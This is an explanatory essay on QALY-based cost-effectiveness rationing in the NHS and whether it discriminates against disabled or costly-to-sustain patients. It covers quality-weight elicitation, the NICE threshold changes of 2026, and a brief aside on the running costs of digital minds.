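# Cost-effectiveness thresholds, QALYs and discrimination against beings that are costly to sustain

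## Rationing by cost per unit of health, and the objection to it

Cost-effectiveness analysis is a method of deciding which medical treatments a public health service or insurer should pay for. An analyst estimates how much health a treatment adds, divides the extra cost by that amount, and compares the result with what the same money could do for other patients. Health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the unit used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises new treatments for the National Health Service in England and Wales. Since the 1980s philosophers and disability organisations have objected that the method discriminates against disabled and chronically ill people.

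### The budget and the unit

A health service with a fixed budget cannot fund every treatment that would benefit a patient. *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore treats rationing as unavoidable and points out that much of it is hidden. A doctor who calls a treatment futile is often roughly weighing cost against benefit without saying so. One argument for an explicit method is that if rationing will happen anyway, patients should be able to see the rule. Another is efficiency. Beckstead and Ord note in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that funding treatments in order of QALYs gained per dollar produces the largest total health gain the budget allows.

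One QALY is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Each state of health has a quality weight, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Researchers get these weights mostly from surveys in which people compare states of health. Multiplying years by the weight gives QALYs, so twenty years at a weight of 0.5 come to 10 QALYs, the same as ten years in full health. The benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs a patient can expect with it minus the number they can expect without it.

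*How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, by John, Millum and Wasserman, describes two patients for whom the method gives an answer few would dispute. Yin has been in a traffic accident and will be paraplegic without surgery. Sam will have an unstable ankle without surgery. Both have 40 years to live, and surgery would restore either of them to full health. If a year with paraplegia counts as 0.55 of a year in full health, and a year with the unstable ankle as 0.80, surgery adds 0.45 QALYs a year for Yin, or 18 in total, and 0.20 a year for Sam, or 8 in total. If the operations cost the same and there is only enough money for one, Yin has priority.

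The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Suppose each operation costs £36,000. Yin's then costs £2,000 per QALY and Sam's costs £4,500. The opportunity cost of treating one patient is the health that others lose because the money was not spent on them. If the payer funds Sam's operation instead of Yin's, the opportunity cost is Yin's 18 QALYs.

Payers usually set a threshold, the highest cost per QALY that they will normally accept, and test each new treatment against it, rather than ranking all treatments in one list and funding them in order. Nielsen (2025) observes in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* that the threshold is often more of a range than a single figure. A treatment that passes goes to every patient with the condition, disabled or not.

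### Valentina and Deepak

The problem arises when the treatment saves a life. In a second case from John and colleagues, Valentina and Deepak both need a liver transplant to survive, and each will live 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy, so her years have a weight of 1.0 and she gains 20 QALYs. Deepak is paraplegic, so his years have a weight of 0.55 and he gains 11 QALYs. The method therefore ranks Valentina first.

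The weight of 0.55 comes from earlier survey research, and John and colleagues say they do not endorse it. The exact figure matters little. At 0.95 Deepak would gain 19 QALYs and still come second, and only a weight of 1 would bring him level. Yet the low weight for paraplegia is also why Yin came first. If curing paraplegia adds 0.45 QALYs for each year lived, then a year lived with it can count for only 0.55.

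Many people think Valentina and Deepak should have equal priority, including, according to John and colleagues, people who agree that paraplegia usually lowers quality of life. Agencies such as NICE seldom choose between two named patients, but the same arithmetic can apply when they choose between treatments. Nielsen imagines two life-prolonging treatments for different conditions, each with ten patients, and money for only one. One patient in the first group has a disability, as do five in the second. Treatment gives a patient without a disability 20 more years at full weight, and a patient with a disability 15 more years at a weight of 0.8. The first group gains 192 QALYs and the second 160.

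If every year counted at full weight, the totals would be 195 and 175, so the second group's shorter lives account for 20 of the 32 QALYs in the gap. Its lower quality weight accounts for the other 12. Both reduce the total for the second group's treatment, though nobody has compared one patient with another.

### The charge and the short reply

The philosopher John Harris, who pressed the objection first and most forcefully, called it double jeopardy. Illness or disability has already harmed a person, and because of it they now get lower priority for life-saving care. *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) states the objection fairly but defends QALYs against it. The objection became widely known in the United States after Oregon tried in 1992 to rank treatments for its Medicaid programme.

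Some versions of the charge get the arithmetic wrong. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, a 2026 paper on the ethics of the National Health Service, reports critics as saying that the method treats some QALYs as worth more than others depending on who receives them. But the method counts a QALY for Deepak exactly as much as one for Valentina. The number of QALYs that a year of life yields differs between them, and an effective objection has to address that difference.

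Defenders usually reply that the QALY formula contains no term for who the patient is. Economists express this as "a QALY is a QALY", a principle that *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* describes as widely assumed but not universally accepted. Defenders also argue, according to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Cost-Effectiveness and the Avoidance of Discrimination in Healthcare*, that people can have equal moral status without having lives that are equally good for them. Critics already accept this when they let a doctor choose, for a single patient, the treatment that leaves the better quality of life. A philosopher's blog post, *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014), argues more bluntly that Deepak's bad luck is a reason for outrage at the unfairness of the world, but that the policy of helping the patients who stand to gain most is not to blame for it.

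The reply answers anyone who thinks the formula penalizes people for being disabled. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that 11 and 20 measure what Deepak and Valentina stand to lose, since each would lose all the life open to them.

### Discrimination and equality, each in two senses

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "discrimination". In its neutral sense, the word means worse treatment connected with membership of a group, whether or not the treatment is unjust. Ranking Deepak below Valentina because of his paraplegia is discrimination in this sense, and a defender of QALYs can admit that. In its moral sense, discrimination is wrong by definition, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Nielsen adopts a broad test, on which differential treatment is wrongful if it disrespects its victims or harms them compared with others. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts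 that cost-effective rationing discriminates against disabled and older people but denies that it must do so unjustly, a position that is consistent only if the two senses are kept distinct.

Discrimination can also be direct or indirect. A rule that named disabled people and put them last would discriminate directly. A planner who maximises QALYs need not have disabled people in mind at all, so Lippert-Rasmussen considers indirect discrimination, where an action disadvantages a group out of proportion to the good it does for others. Proportionality involves a moral judgement, so calculating how much a group loses is not enough to show that the loss is disproportionate.

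Equal consideration of interests means that like interests count alike, whoever has them. It does not by itself require giving everyone the same amount. Suppose two patients are in equal pain, but one needs twice the usual dose of a drug to relieve it. Giving both the usual dose would leave that patient in pain, so equal consideration is a reason to give that patient more. *Disability and Health Care Rationing* draws much the same distinction in discussing the United Nations convention on disability rights, which on its reading requires treatment as an equal rather than equal treatment.

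Valentina and Deepak cannot receive equal provision, because the example does not allow them to share the liver. The closest alternative is an equal chance, such as a coin toss. The principle of equal consideration does not readily settle the case either, because both sides can accept it. Defenders of QALYs hold that they have considered Deepak's interest in the transplant on the same terms as Valentina's and found it smaller, while their opponents hold that the two interests are equal.

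If the drug runs short, two doses could relieve either one patient who needs a double dose or two others in the same pain who need one dose each. All three have an equal interest in relief, and counting those interests equally seems to favour treating the two. The first patient would then go without only because their relief takes more of the drug, even though they would benefit as much as either of the others.

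### A smaller benefit or a higher cost

A patient's treatment can have a high cost per QALY for two reasons. On the benefit route, the counted benefit is small, because the patient will not live as long or because each year carries a low weight. On the cost route, the care costs more for the same result. The case of Valentina and Deepak illustrates only the benefit route, because the scarce resource is an organ and cost is not a factor.

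To see the two together, suppose there are plenty of livers but not enough money, and add a third patient, Ines. She has a rare blood condition that does not affect her daily life but makes any surgery long and expensive. After the transplant she will live 20 years in full health. The prices here are invented.

| Patient | Years gained | Quality weight | QALYs gained | Cost of transplant | Cost per QALY | Cost per QALY with every weight set to 1 |
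|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentina | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | £220,000 | £11,000 | £11,000 |
| Deepak | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | £220,000 | £20,000 | £11,000 |
| Ines | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | £400,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

A payer who applied a threshold of £15,000 patient by patient would turn away both Deepak and Ines. The last column shows the effect of the most obvious fix, counting every year of life the same whatever the patient's health. This brings Deepak level with Valentina but doesn't help Ines. No correction to how benefits are counted would help her, because her benefit was never undercounted.

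*Disability and Health Care Rationing* includes a case of this kind, in which a disability makes treatment longer and more expensive although the outcome is the same as anyone else's. The entry reaches no firm verdict. Passing over the disabled patient seems unfair if the difference in cost is trivial, but the case for efficiency gets stronger if the difference is enormous. The entry also says that the cost side is "rarely considered by bioethicists" and calls this a gap in the debate. The gap is odd, because the complaint about cost is familiar outside philosophy. Kelly Israel and Sara van Geertruyden, writing for an American patients' campaign, open *It Is Time to Let Go of the QALY's Legacy of Discrimination* by saying that disabled people are constantly told they are "too expensive to treat". They object to the QALY, but a payer that gave it up and compared treatments by cost per year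 of life could still find the same people too expensive.

Many disabled patients face both obstacles, because their years of life receive a lower weight and complications make their treatment more expensive. For some, the extra expense also recurs every year. A patient's background cost is the yearly cost of keeping them alive, excluding the price of the treatment under assessment. A person who depends on a ventilator has a high background cost for as long as they live.

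### Minds that run on hardware

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for computer systems capable of subjective experience. It is unsettled whether any such system has interests that matter morally, partly because rival theories point to different markers of consciousness and it is doubtful that those markers are reliable in machines, as *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) explains. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now and adds that what it takes to have welfare or rights is controversial.

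If some of them do have such interests, the main concern is that rationing would disadvantage them because of their cost. A digital mind has a running cost, which covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to keep it active for a given time. This resembles the background cost of the patient on the ventilator more than the price of an operation. The mind might be in perfect condition, with nothing to lower its quality weight, and still be expensive to keep going.

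The human could also be the one that costs more to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect a quality-adjusted life year to become far cheaper to provide for a humanlike digital mind than for a person. They ask the reader to suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, and they think this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. On those figures, the same energy would provide either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. The ratio is 120 to 1 even with every quality weight set to 1, so it doesn't depend on either kind of life being better.

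## How a year of life gets a quality weight

Deepak came second to Valentina because a year with paraplegia carried a weight of 0.55. Some critics think that even an accurate weight would be an unjust reason to put him second. Others object more simply that the weight is wrong because it comes from people who have never lived with paraplegia. Judging that objection requires knowing how researchers arrive at the number.

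### From a questionnaire to a number

The process starts with a description of the patient's health. NICE prefers a questionnaire called EQ-5D, on which patients report problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of answer in each area, and the newer EQ-5D-5L has five, from no problems to extreme problems. Researchers write a health state as five digits, so 11111 means no problems in any area and 55555 means the worst level in every area. Five areas with five levels each give 3,125 possible states.

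The patient's answers describe a health state but don't give it a weight. To get the weight, researchers ask members of the general public to value states that most of them have never been in. The usual method is the time trade-off, and *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work* (Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version.

Suppose a respondent, Asha, has to value a health state with severe mobility problems and moderate pain. She imagines living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers her a shorter life in full health instead. She would accept eight years and refuse three. The interviewer keeps changing the offer until she has no preference, at 5.5 years. She would therefore give up 4.5 of the ten years to be rid of the problems. If she is indifferent at *x* healthy years, her value for the state is *x*/10,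 which here is 0.55.

A standard gamble uses risk instead of time. Asha chooses between staying in the state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.55, the weight is again 0.55. The two methods can give different weights because people's answers also depend on their attitudes to risk and time, which have little to do with how bad the state is. Someone who dreads any gamble with death will accept only a high *p*, which raises the standard gamble weight. Someone who cares little about the last years of a decade will give them up readily, which lowers the time trade-off weight.

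There are too many states, 3,125 in all, to value each one directly in interviews. For the latest UK figures, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults, nearly all by video call, and each adult valued ten states. The researchers then used a statistical model to turn the answers into a value set, a rule that gives every state a weight. The study's published plan, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), calls for valuing 102 states and using a model in which the weight starts at 1 and loses a fixed amount for each problem, depending on its level. In such a model, being unable to walk lowers the weight by the same amount for everyone who reports it, whether they have a good wheelchair and a lift or live up three flights of stairs. Those circumstances can affect the weight only through what people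 report in the other four areas.

Before the real tasks in the interview, respondents practise on the state "being in a wheelchair", which the interviewer uses to show them that a state can be better or worse than being dead. The practice answer doesn't enter the value set, but the example is an odd one to start with because it presents "worse than dead" as a possible answer about life in a wheelchair.

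### States below zero

Asha may think some states are so bad that she would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. The ordinary trade-off can't measure this, because she cannot accept fewer than zero healthy years. The interviewer therefore adds ten years of full health before the ten bad ones, and looks for the number of healthy years, *x*, followed by death, that Asha finds just as good as the twenty-year life. The weight is (*x* − 10)/10. If *x* is six, she would give up four healthy years to avoid the bad decade, and the weight is −0.4. The lowest possible weight is −1, when she would give up all ten.

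The number of health states valued below zero depends heavily on the study. The old UK value set for EQ-5D-3L, based on interviews from the early 1990s, put more than a third of its states below zero, and the worst was −0.594. In the EQ-5D-5L value set for England, published in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018), only 5.1 per cent of states were negative and the worst was −0.285. In the new UK set, the worst state is −0.567. It seems unlikely that opinion changed that much and then changed back. Stolk and colleagues report that in the first wave of EQ-5D-5L studies, which included the English one, some interviewers regularly left out the explanation of the worse-than-dead task and so collected no negative values. NICE declined to use the English set because of doubts about its data and modelling.

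Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, criticizes negative weights. If a patient's state has a weight of −0.2, a treatment that gives them ten more years in it produces −2 QALYs. This counts as a loss to the health of the population, so the treatment would fail at any threshold, even if it were free. Schneider points out that patients in these states usually consider their lives well worth living, and that the negative weight reflects what the general public thinks of such lives.

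Counting survival as a loss is more serious than giving Deepak 11 QALYs against Valentina's 20, because Deepak's survival still counts as a gain. Patients should be allowed to refuse life-prolonging treatment because of the state they are in, and a defender of the method could point out that some do. But their refusals don't justify a payer recording a loss when someone who wants to live goes on living. This argument applies only to negative weights, however, and a value set could drop those without changing any weight between 0 and 1.

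### The value set NICE uses in 2026

Until this year NICE required analysts to use the old EQ-5D-3L value set, and to convert their data to it if patients had filled in the newer EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new UK value set for EQ-5D-5L. NICE's consultation paper, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), had proposed using the new set only in new evaluations, without reopening older decisions.

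The new weights are higher on average and closer together, especially for the mild and moderate states that most trial patients are in. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, expects this to favour treatments that extend life over those that improve it. The weights rose partly because people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, as NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains, though the questionnaire and the interview methods have also changed. NICE's manuals still call for the preferences of a representative sample of the UK population.

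### Patients and the public disagree

That choice matters because patients mostly value their own health above the figure the general population gives to the same EQ-5D state. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call this a near-universal finding internationally. They compared the values that 396 members of the New Zealand public gave to 13 EQ-5D states in a 1999 survey with the values that 2,099 injured New Zealanders gave to their own health between 2007 and 2009.

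A comparison like this can reveal a gap but does little to explain it. The public imagined a state from a brief description, while the injured people judged their overall present health, eight years or more later. Many injuries also heal, so an injured person's rating may include some hope of recovery that a person with paraplegia would not share. Lundberg notes in *Disability and Health State Utility Values* that the gap also varies between populations and between areas of life.

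One explanation is that people adapt. A person who becomes paraplegic learns to use a wheelchair, rearranges their home and job, and may come to care about different things. Members of the public who try to imagine ten years of paraplegia may picture mostly the first few months. If so, both groups could be right, because the public is judging what it is like to become disabled, while disabled people are judging what it is like to live with a disability.

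Or the public may not know what living with a disability is like. Respondents may think of what a disabled person can't do and overlook everything that stays the same. In *Disability Discrimination and Patient-Sensitive Health-Related Quality of Life*, Nielsen (2022) draws here on the philosophers Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter, who looked at happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement and found that quite different disabilities are in principle compatible with most of these goods. Their argument is about what is possible, and Nielsen warns against reading it as proof that disabled people are never worse off.

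Prejudice is harder to separate from ignorance. Lundberg argues that where buildings are inaccessible and discrimination is common, people will struggle to believe that a disabled person can live well. Disabled respondents can absorb the same attitude, so asking them would not automatically remove it. Lundberg adds that the weights combine the harm caused by an impairment with the harm caused by barriers such as steps. If the steps cause most of the harm, it might be better to spend the money on a ramp than on a cure.

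All three explanations give some reason to trust patients' ratings over the public's, but lowered expectations would be a reason to distrust patients' ratings. Someone who has had little for a long time may call their life good because they have stopped hoping for anything better, and a high rating would then hide a real loss.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this way of discounting what disabled people say. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that physical disability is a way of being different that does not by itself make a person worse off. It can be bad for someone in some respects, or in combination with other circumstances, but so can many other features of a body. Attributing a disabled person's contentment to lowered expectations already assumes that there was something better to expect. If Barnes is right, replacing the weight of 0.55 with another figure would not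 fix the error, because no single figure could describe what paraplegia does to every life.

Some evidence counts against resignation as the general explanation. Lundberg cites research in which many disabled people say they would choose to stay disabled even if they could stop being disabled, and a person who was merely resigned would presumably choose to stop. But one of the two works cited was a survey of disabled activists and the other concerns autism, so neither is much evidence about people with, for example, chronic pain. The explanations probably apply in different proportions to different conditions.

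### Asking the patients instead

In *How to avoid unfair discrimination against disabled patients in healthcare resource allocation* (2012), Sinclair argues that disabled patients currently have to clear a higher cost-effectiveness hurdle than others, and that the alternative ways of valuing treatments in the literature all leave that hurdle in place. Sinclair therefore proposes that researchers survey the population a treatment is meant for, instead of relying on the public's ratings.

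The usual argument for asking the public is that the public pays. Lundberg replies that a health service is supposed to direct resources to those who need them most, and that a majority's guesses about a minority are a poor guide to that need. A representative sample includes some disabled people, but this does not help much because the majority will outweigh them.

Health economists have also replied to Sinclair that the values the public gives to disabled states depend partly on how those states are described. Sinclair had assumed that public values always put disabled states lower, and that a standard questionnaire forces this result. The mobility question in EQ-5D, for example, is about walking. A wheelchair user who gets everywhere without difficulty must still report being unable to walk about, and the public then values that phrase. A question about getting around might give the same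 person a much better score, with the public still doing the valuing. This is a good reason to examine the wording before changing who does the valuing. Rewording would help less for someone in constant pain, because pain is likely to get a low value however the questionnaire describes it.

No matter who supplies it, a higher weight would help Deepak but disadvantage Yin, whose operation prevents paraplegia. The table shows both results, with Yin's operation still priced at £36,000.

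| Weight of a year with paraplegia | QALYs from Deepak's transplant (20 years) | QALYs from Yin's surgery (40 years) | Cost per QALY of Yin's surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11 | 18 | £2,000 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 8 | £4,500 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2 | £18,000 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0 | No gain to divide by |

Sam's ankle operation adds 8 QALYs. If people with paraplegia rated their lives at 0.95 and the weight for an unstable ankle stayed at 0.80, the payer would fund Sam's operation instead of treating Yin's paraplegia.

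Whether that is a mistake depends on why the ratings are high. If people with paraplegia really would give up only half a year in ten to walk again, surgery is worth less to them than outsiders suppose, and Yin's lower place may be correct. If they rate their lives highly because they adapted years ago, their ratings leave out the period of adapting that Yin still faces and that the operation would spare her. If they have lowered their expectations, 0.95 understates her loss.

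NICE's change of value set also raised the weights of many imperfect states, so it gives an idea of how large the effect can be in practice. NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 decisions from 37 past appraisals. For non-cancer medicines that don't extend life, such as treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, NICE reports that the median QALY gain fell by 37 per cent. If the cost stays the same, that fall raises the cost per QALY by about 59 per cent, which matches the median rise in the reanalysis. For cancer medicines, the cost per QALY fell by a median of 12 per cent.

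NICE acknowledges that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy or ulcerative colitis may lose from the change, and that these conditions could count as disabilities under the Equality Act 2010. Cancer also counts as a disability under the Act, and people with cancer stand to gain. The 59 per cent figure comes from only 11 estimates, and NICE expects that modest price cuts would prevent most of the harm to patients' access. Even so, the change suggests that higher weights for disabled states are not necessarily good for disabled people.

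### A weight that depends on the treatment

Nielsen tries to keep the gain for Deepak without the loss for Yin. He proposes measuring only what a treatment does about the condition it targets, from the point of view of the patient who has that condition. In his example, patients A and B will both die without treatment and will both live 60 years with it. B also has an unrelated disability that gives each year a quality weight of 0.9. The standard method gives 60 QALYs to A and 54 to B. Nielsen's patient-sensitive measure gives 60 to each, because the treatment works equally well for both.

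The argument rests on need. Before they fell ill, neither patient had a claim to the treatment, since it would have done nothing for either of them, and B's disability gave B no special claim to it. The illness then gave both the same need. Nielsen also borrows the philosopher Frances Kamm's idea that a person who can get only half of what others have may reasonably want it as much as others want the whole. B therefore doesn't have to accept the justification that the treatment is worth more in someone else's body.

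Nielsen's measure values the effect of a treatment, not the patient's life as a whole. Nielsen considers a new pill that cures paraplegia, which might seem to achieve nothing if a life with paraplegia counts as 1. The measure would still value the pill highly, because its effect would be very large, and paraplegia would not reduce the value of a liver transplant. A disability still reduces the count if it shortens life or makes the treatment work less well. The measure would also not help Ines, whose only obstacle was cost.

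The two answers cause a problem when the payer has to add them together. Suppose Deepak gets his liver and takes the pill the next day. On Nielsen's measure, the transplant brings 20 QALYs. If the pill lifts each of his 20 years from 0.55 to 1, it brings another 9. Deepak has then gained 29 QALYs in 20 years, while Valentina, who was in full health throughout, has gained 20. Nielsen could answer that the measure is only for setting priorities between patients who need treatment, not for adding up the QALYs in a life. But a payer with a fixed budget needs totals, because it has to know how much health other patients lose when it funds the transplant or the pill. It can't work that out with a unit that can count 29 years of full health in 20 years of life.

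## How a threshold decides what is paid for

Whether a payer should buy a treatment depends on how many QALYs it brings and on the threshold, which converts that number into a sum of money.

### From a ratio to a highest price

Call the threshold *k*. Let ΔC be the extra cost of a treatment and ΔQ the extra QALYs it brings, both compared with the care patients get now. The payer accepts the treatment if

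ΔC ÷ ΔQ ≤ *k*

As long as the treatment adds some health, multiplying both sides by ΔQ gives the same rule in another form:

ΔC ≤ *k* × ΔQ

The most the payer will spend is therefore *k* times the QALYs gained. At £25,000 per QALY, that is £500,000 for Valentina's transplant, which brings 20 QALYs, and £275,000 for Deepak's, which brings 11. These figures ignore discounting, which counts future costs and health for less than present ones and would lower both limits.

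Suppose the transplant costs £300,000. Valentina's then costs £15,000 per QALY and passes, while Deepak's costs about £27,300 per QALY and fails. At any price between the two limits, a payer who decided patient by patient would save Valentina and let Deepak die. A higher threshold would help Deepak if it raised his limit above the price, but his limit would still be 55 per cent of hers, whatever the value of *k*. The difference in pounds would grow, from £225,000 at a threshold of £25,000 to £315,000 at £35,000.

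Ines has a blood condition that adds £180,000 to the cost of her operation. She gains the same 20 QALYs as Valentina, so she has the same £500,000 limit, but hers also has to cover the extra £180,000. If the ordinary price rose to £350,000, Valentina's operation would still be within the limit, but Ines's would exceed it at £530,000.

Most treatments NICE assesses are medicines, and the manufacturer proposes the price. A company that can estimate ΔQ can work out the highest price NICE is likely to accept, and it has little reason to ask for much less. When *k* goes up, the NHS can approve a few more medicines, but it may also pay more for ones it would have approved anyway.

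### Two ways to justify the number

One way to choose *k* is to estimate from evidence what the money would otherwise buy. If existing services produce one QALY for every £15,000, a payer who spends £30,000 on a drug that brings one QALY takes two QALYs from other patients. On this view, *k* should be £15,000, and a payer who sets it higher makes the population less healthy.

The alternative is to base the threshold on what society is willing to pay for a QALY, given the other things people could spend the money on. That may well be more than £15,000, but this is mainly an argument for a bigger health budget. While the budget stays fixed, money for an expensive drug still comes out of care that produces QALYs more cheaply, however much people value a QALY.

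A threshold above the opportunity cost makes more sense if new medicines bring benefits that QALYs leave out. *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, argues this and recommends a threshold that reflects society's priorities, including innovation and economic growth as well as health. The position is coherent, but it means accepting that some patients lose health for the sake of industrial policy.

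Willingness to pay has a larger role in the United States, which has no single fixed budget for health care. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private non-profit body, assesses drugs but doesn't buy them. It has set its benchmarks at the prices at which a drug would cost $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY, well above NICE's standard range. American insurers can raise premiums to cover an expensive drug, so part of the opportunity cost falls on people who pay more or give up their insurance.

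### What £15,000 buys in the NHS

The main English estimate of opportunity cost comes from Claxton, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. They used differences in how much local NHS bodies, then called primary care trusts, spent on the same diseases. Earlier work had estimated how these differences affected deaths from each disease. Claxton and colleagues added an estimate of how a change in the overall NHS budget would spread across 23 areas of spending, then converted the effects on deaths into effects on QALYs. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on spending in 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010.

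OHE (2015) objected that the researchers had so little data that they had to rely on many strong assumptions. The conversion to QALYs looks like the weakest step, because a fall in deaths is only indirect evidence of how well the surviving patients live. OHE receives funding from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), whose members gain from a higher threshold. But Nancy Devlin, one of Claxton's co-authors, also worked at OHE, so the dispute is not simply between industry and academia.

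Most later estimates from the same research group are no higher. The published range is about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY, according to *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a 2026 article critical of how researchers use these numbers. The Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 to assess the effects of its own policies. A lower figure means that the NHS gets more health for its money, so other patients lose more when it spends that money elsewhere.

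At £15,000 per QALY, funding Valentina's £220,000 transplant gives her 20 QALYs and takes 14.7 from other patients. Funding Deepak's takes the same 14.7 from them but gives him 11. Funding Ines's £400,000 operation gives her 20 and takes 26.7 from them.

Counting Deepak's years at full weight would not necessarily reverse his result, even though 20 is more than 14.7. The payer would have to count other patients' years in the same way, because raising the weights only for the patient whose treatment is under review would be inconsistent. Some of those other patients are disabled or chronically ill, so their loss would also be larger than 14.7.

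### New drugs from 2000 to 2020

In *Population-health impact of new drugs* (*The Lancet*, 2024), Naci, Murphy and colleagues applied the £15,000 figure to two decades of NICE decisions. They studied 183 drugs that NICE had recommended and had appraised within five years of first approval. Many had more than one use, so there were 339 appraisals in all. The researchers took the extra cost and extra QALYs per patient from these appraisals. The NHS keeps no central record of how many people take each drug, so they estimated patient numbers by buying sales data, converting it into days of treatment and dividing by the usual length of treatment.

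By one estimate, 19.8 million patients received the drugs and gained 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The same money would have produced 5 million QALYs if spent on existing services at £15,000 per QALY, so the net loss was about 1.25 million. In 233 of the 339 appraisals, the estimated health loss to other patients was larger than the gain from the drug. Cancer drugs accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million QALYs, while drugs against infections produced a net gain.

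For example, in 2010 NICE recommended trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. On the figure of £15,000 per QALY, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for every QALY the cancer patients gained. Naci and colleagues want NICE to publish its decisions in this form so that people can see the losses as clearly as the gains.

The net loss depends heavily on the estimate that existing services produce a QALY for £15,000. Dividing £75.1 billion by 3.75 million QALYs gives an average of about £20,000 per QALY for the new drugs. If existing services also cost £20,000 per QALY, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out. At £30,000, the new drugs would add about 1.25 million more QALYs than they displaced, and Naci and colleagues also report a net gain at that figure. Someone who rejects the York group's estimates therefore has good reason to reject the net loss.

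Prices also fall when a patent expires and other companies can sell copies. Naci and colleagues tested price cuts of up to 90 per cent for drugs with such copies and still found a net loss. But only 35 of the 183 drugs had copies during the period, so the study leaves out savings that came after 2020. Another weakness is that many figures are blacked out in NICE's documents, and NICE turned down a freedom of information request for some of the missing QALY gains, so the researchers had to fill the gaps from other sources.

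### The increase of 2026

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's standard threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY as part of a trade deal with the United States. The United States agreed to put no tariffs on British medicines for about three years, on conditions that include separate agreements with the major British drug companies. *Arrangement between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), published in April 2026 by the Office of the US Trade Representative, contains the new threshold, a 25 per cent increase in the net prices the NHS pays for new medicines, and a commitment to double spending on new medicines from 0.3 per cent of national income to 0.6 per cent by 2036.

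No government had changed the standard threshold since NICE began work in 1999, and NICE did not choose the new one. NICE said it could not act until the Secretary of State for Health and Social Care directed it to, and ministers first had to change the regulations to give themselves that power. In the consultation, 76 per cent of the 203 respondents opposed exempting NICE from consulting on changes that follow from such a direction. Many also feared political interference. The government went ahead with both the power and the exemption in March 2026, and the new threshold took effect in April.

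The Department of Health and Social Care gives the government's reasons in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). The threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments, which the Department considers a matter for elected ministers. It says NICE must remain free to set its other methods independently and on the evidence. But the trade deal covered more than the threshold, since it also committed the government to introducing the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire.

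There is a good democratic case for letting ministers decide how much to spend on medicines, but it doesn't justify the specific range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. OHE, which welcomed the increase, asked whether any evidence supported the figures. The Department still estimates that the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, so even the bottom of the new range is two-thirds above that.

NICE (2025) expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommends about 70, or 91 per cent of those it evaluates. One medicine to benefit is Enhertu, which NICE cleared in September 2026 for a form of breast cancer after a two-year delay. The ABPI estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

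Old decisions stand unless a company has good reason to ask for a new appraisal. NICE does not reconsider medicines it has rejected on cost, so two patients with equally expensive treatments could get different funding decisions because the treatments were appraised at different times.

### The patients nobody can name

A woman with breast cancer knows when the NHS starts to pay for Enhertu, but someone whose heart disease goes untreated because a clinic has fewer nurses will probably never learn that drug spending was part of the reason. Naci told Euronews (2024) that the *Lancet* study had estimated the total QALYs lost without linking them to any specific kind of care.

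In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (*The BMJ*, July 2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill tried to estimate the number of these patients. They calculate that if spending on new medicines rises as promised and the NHS gets no extra money for it, £44.7 billion will shift away from other care in England by the end of 2036. Using published estimates of how NHS spending affects mortality, they predict about 229,000 additional deaths. This forecast covers the whole spending commitment, of which the higher threshold is only one part.

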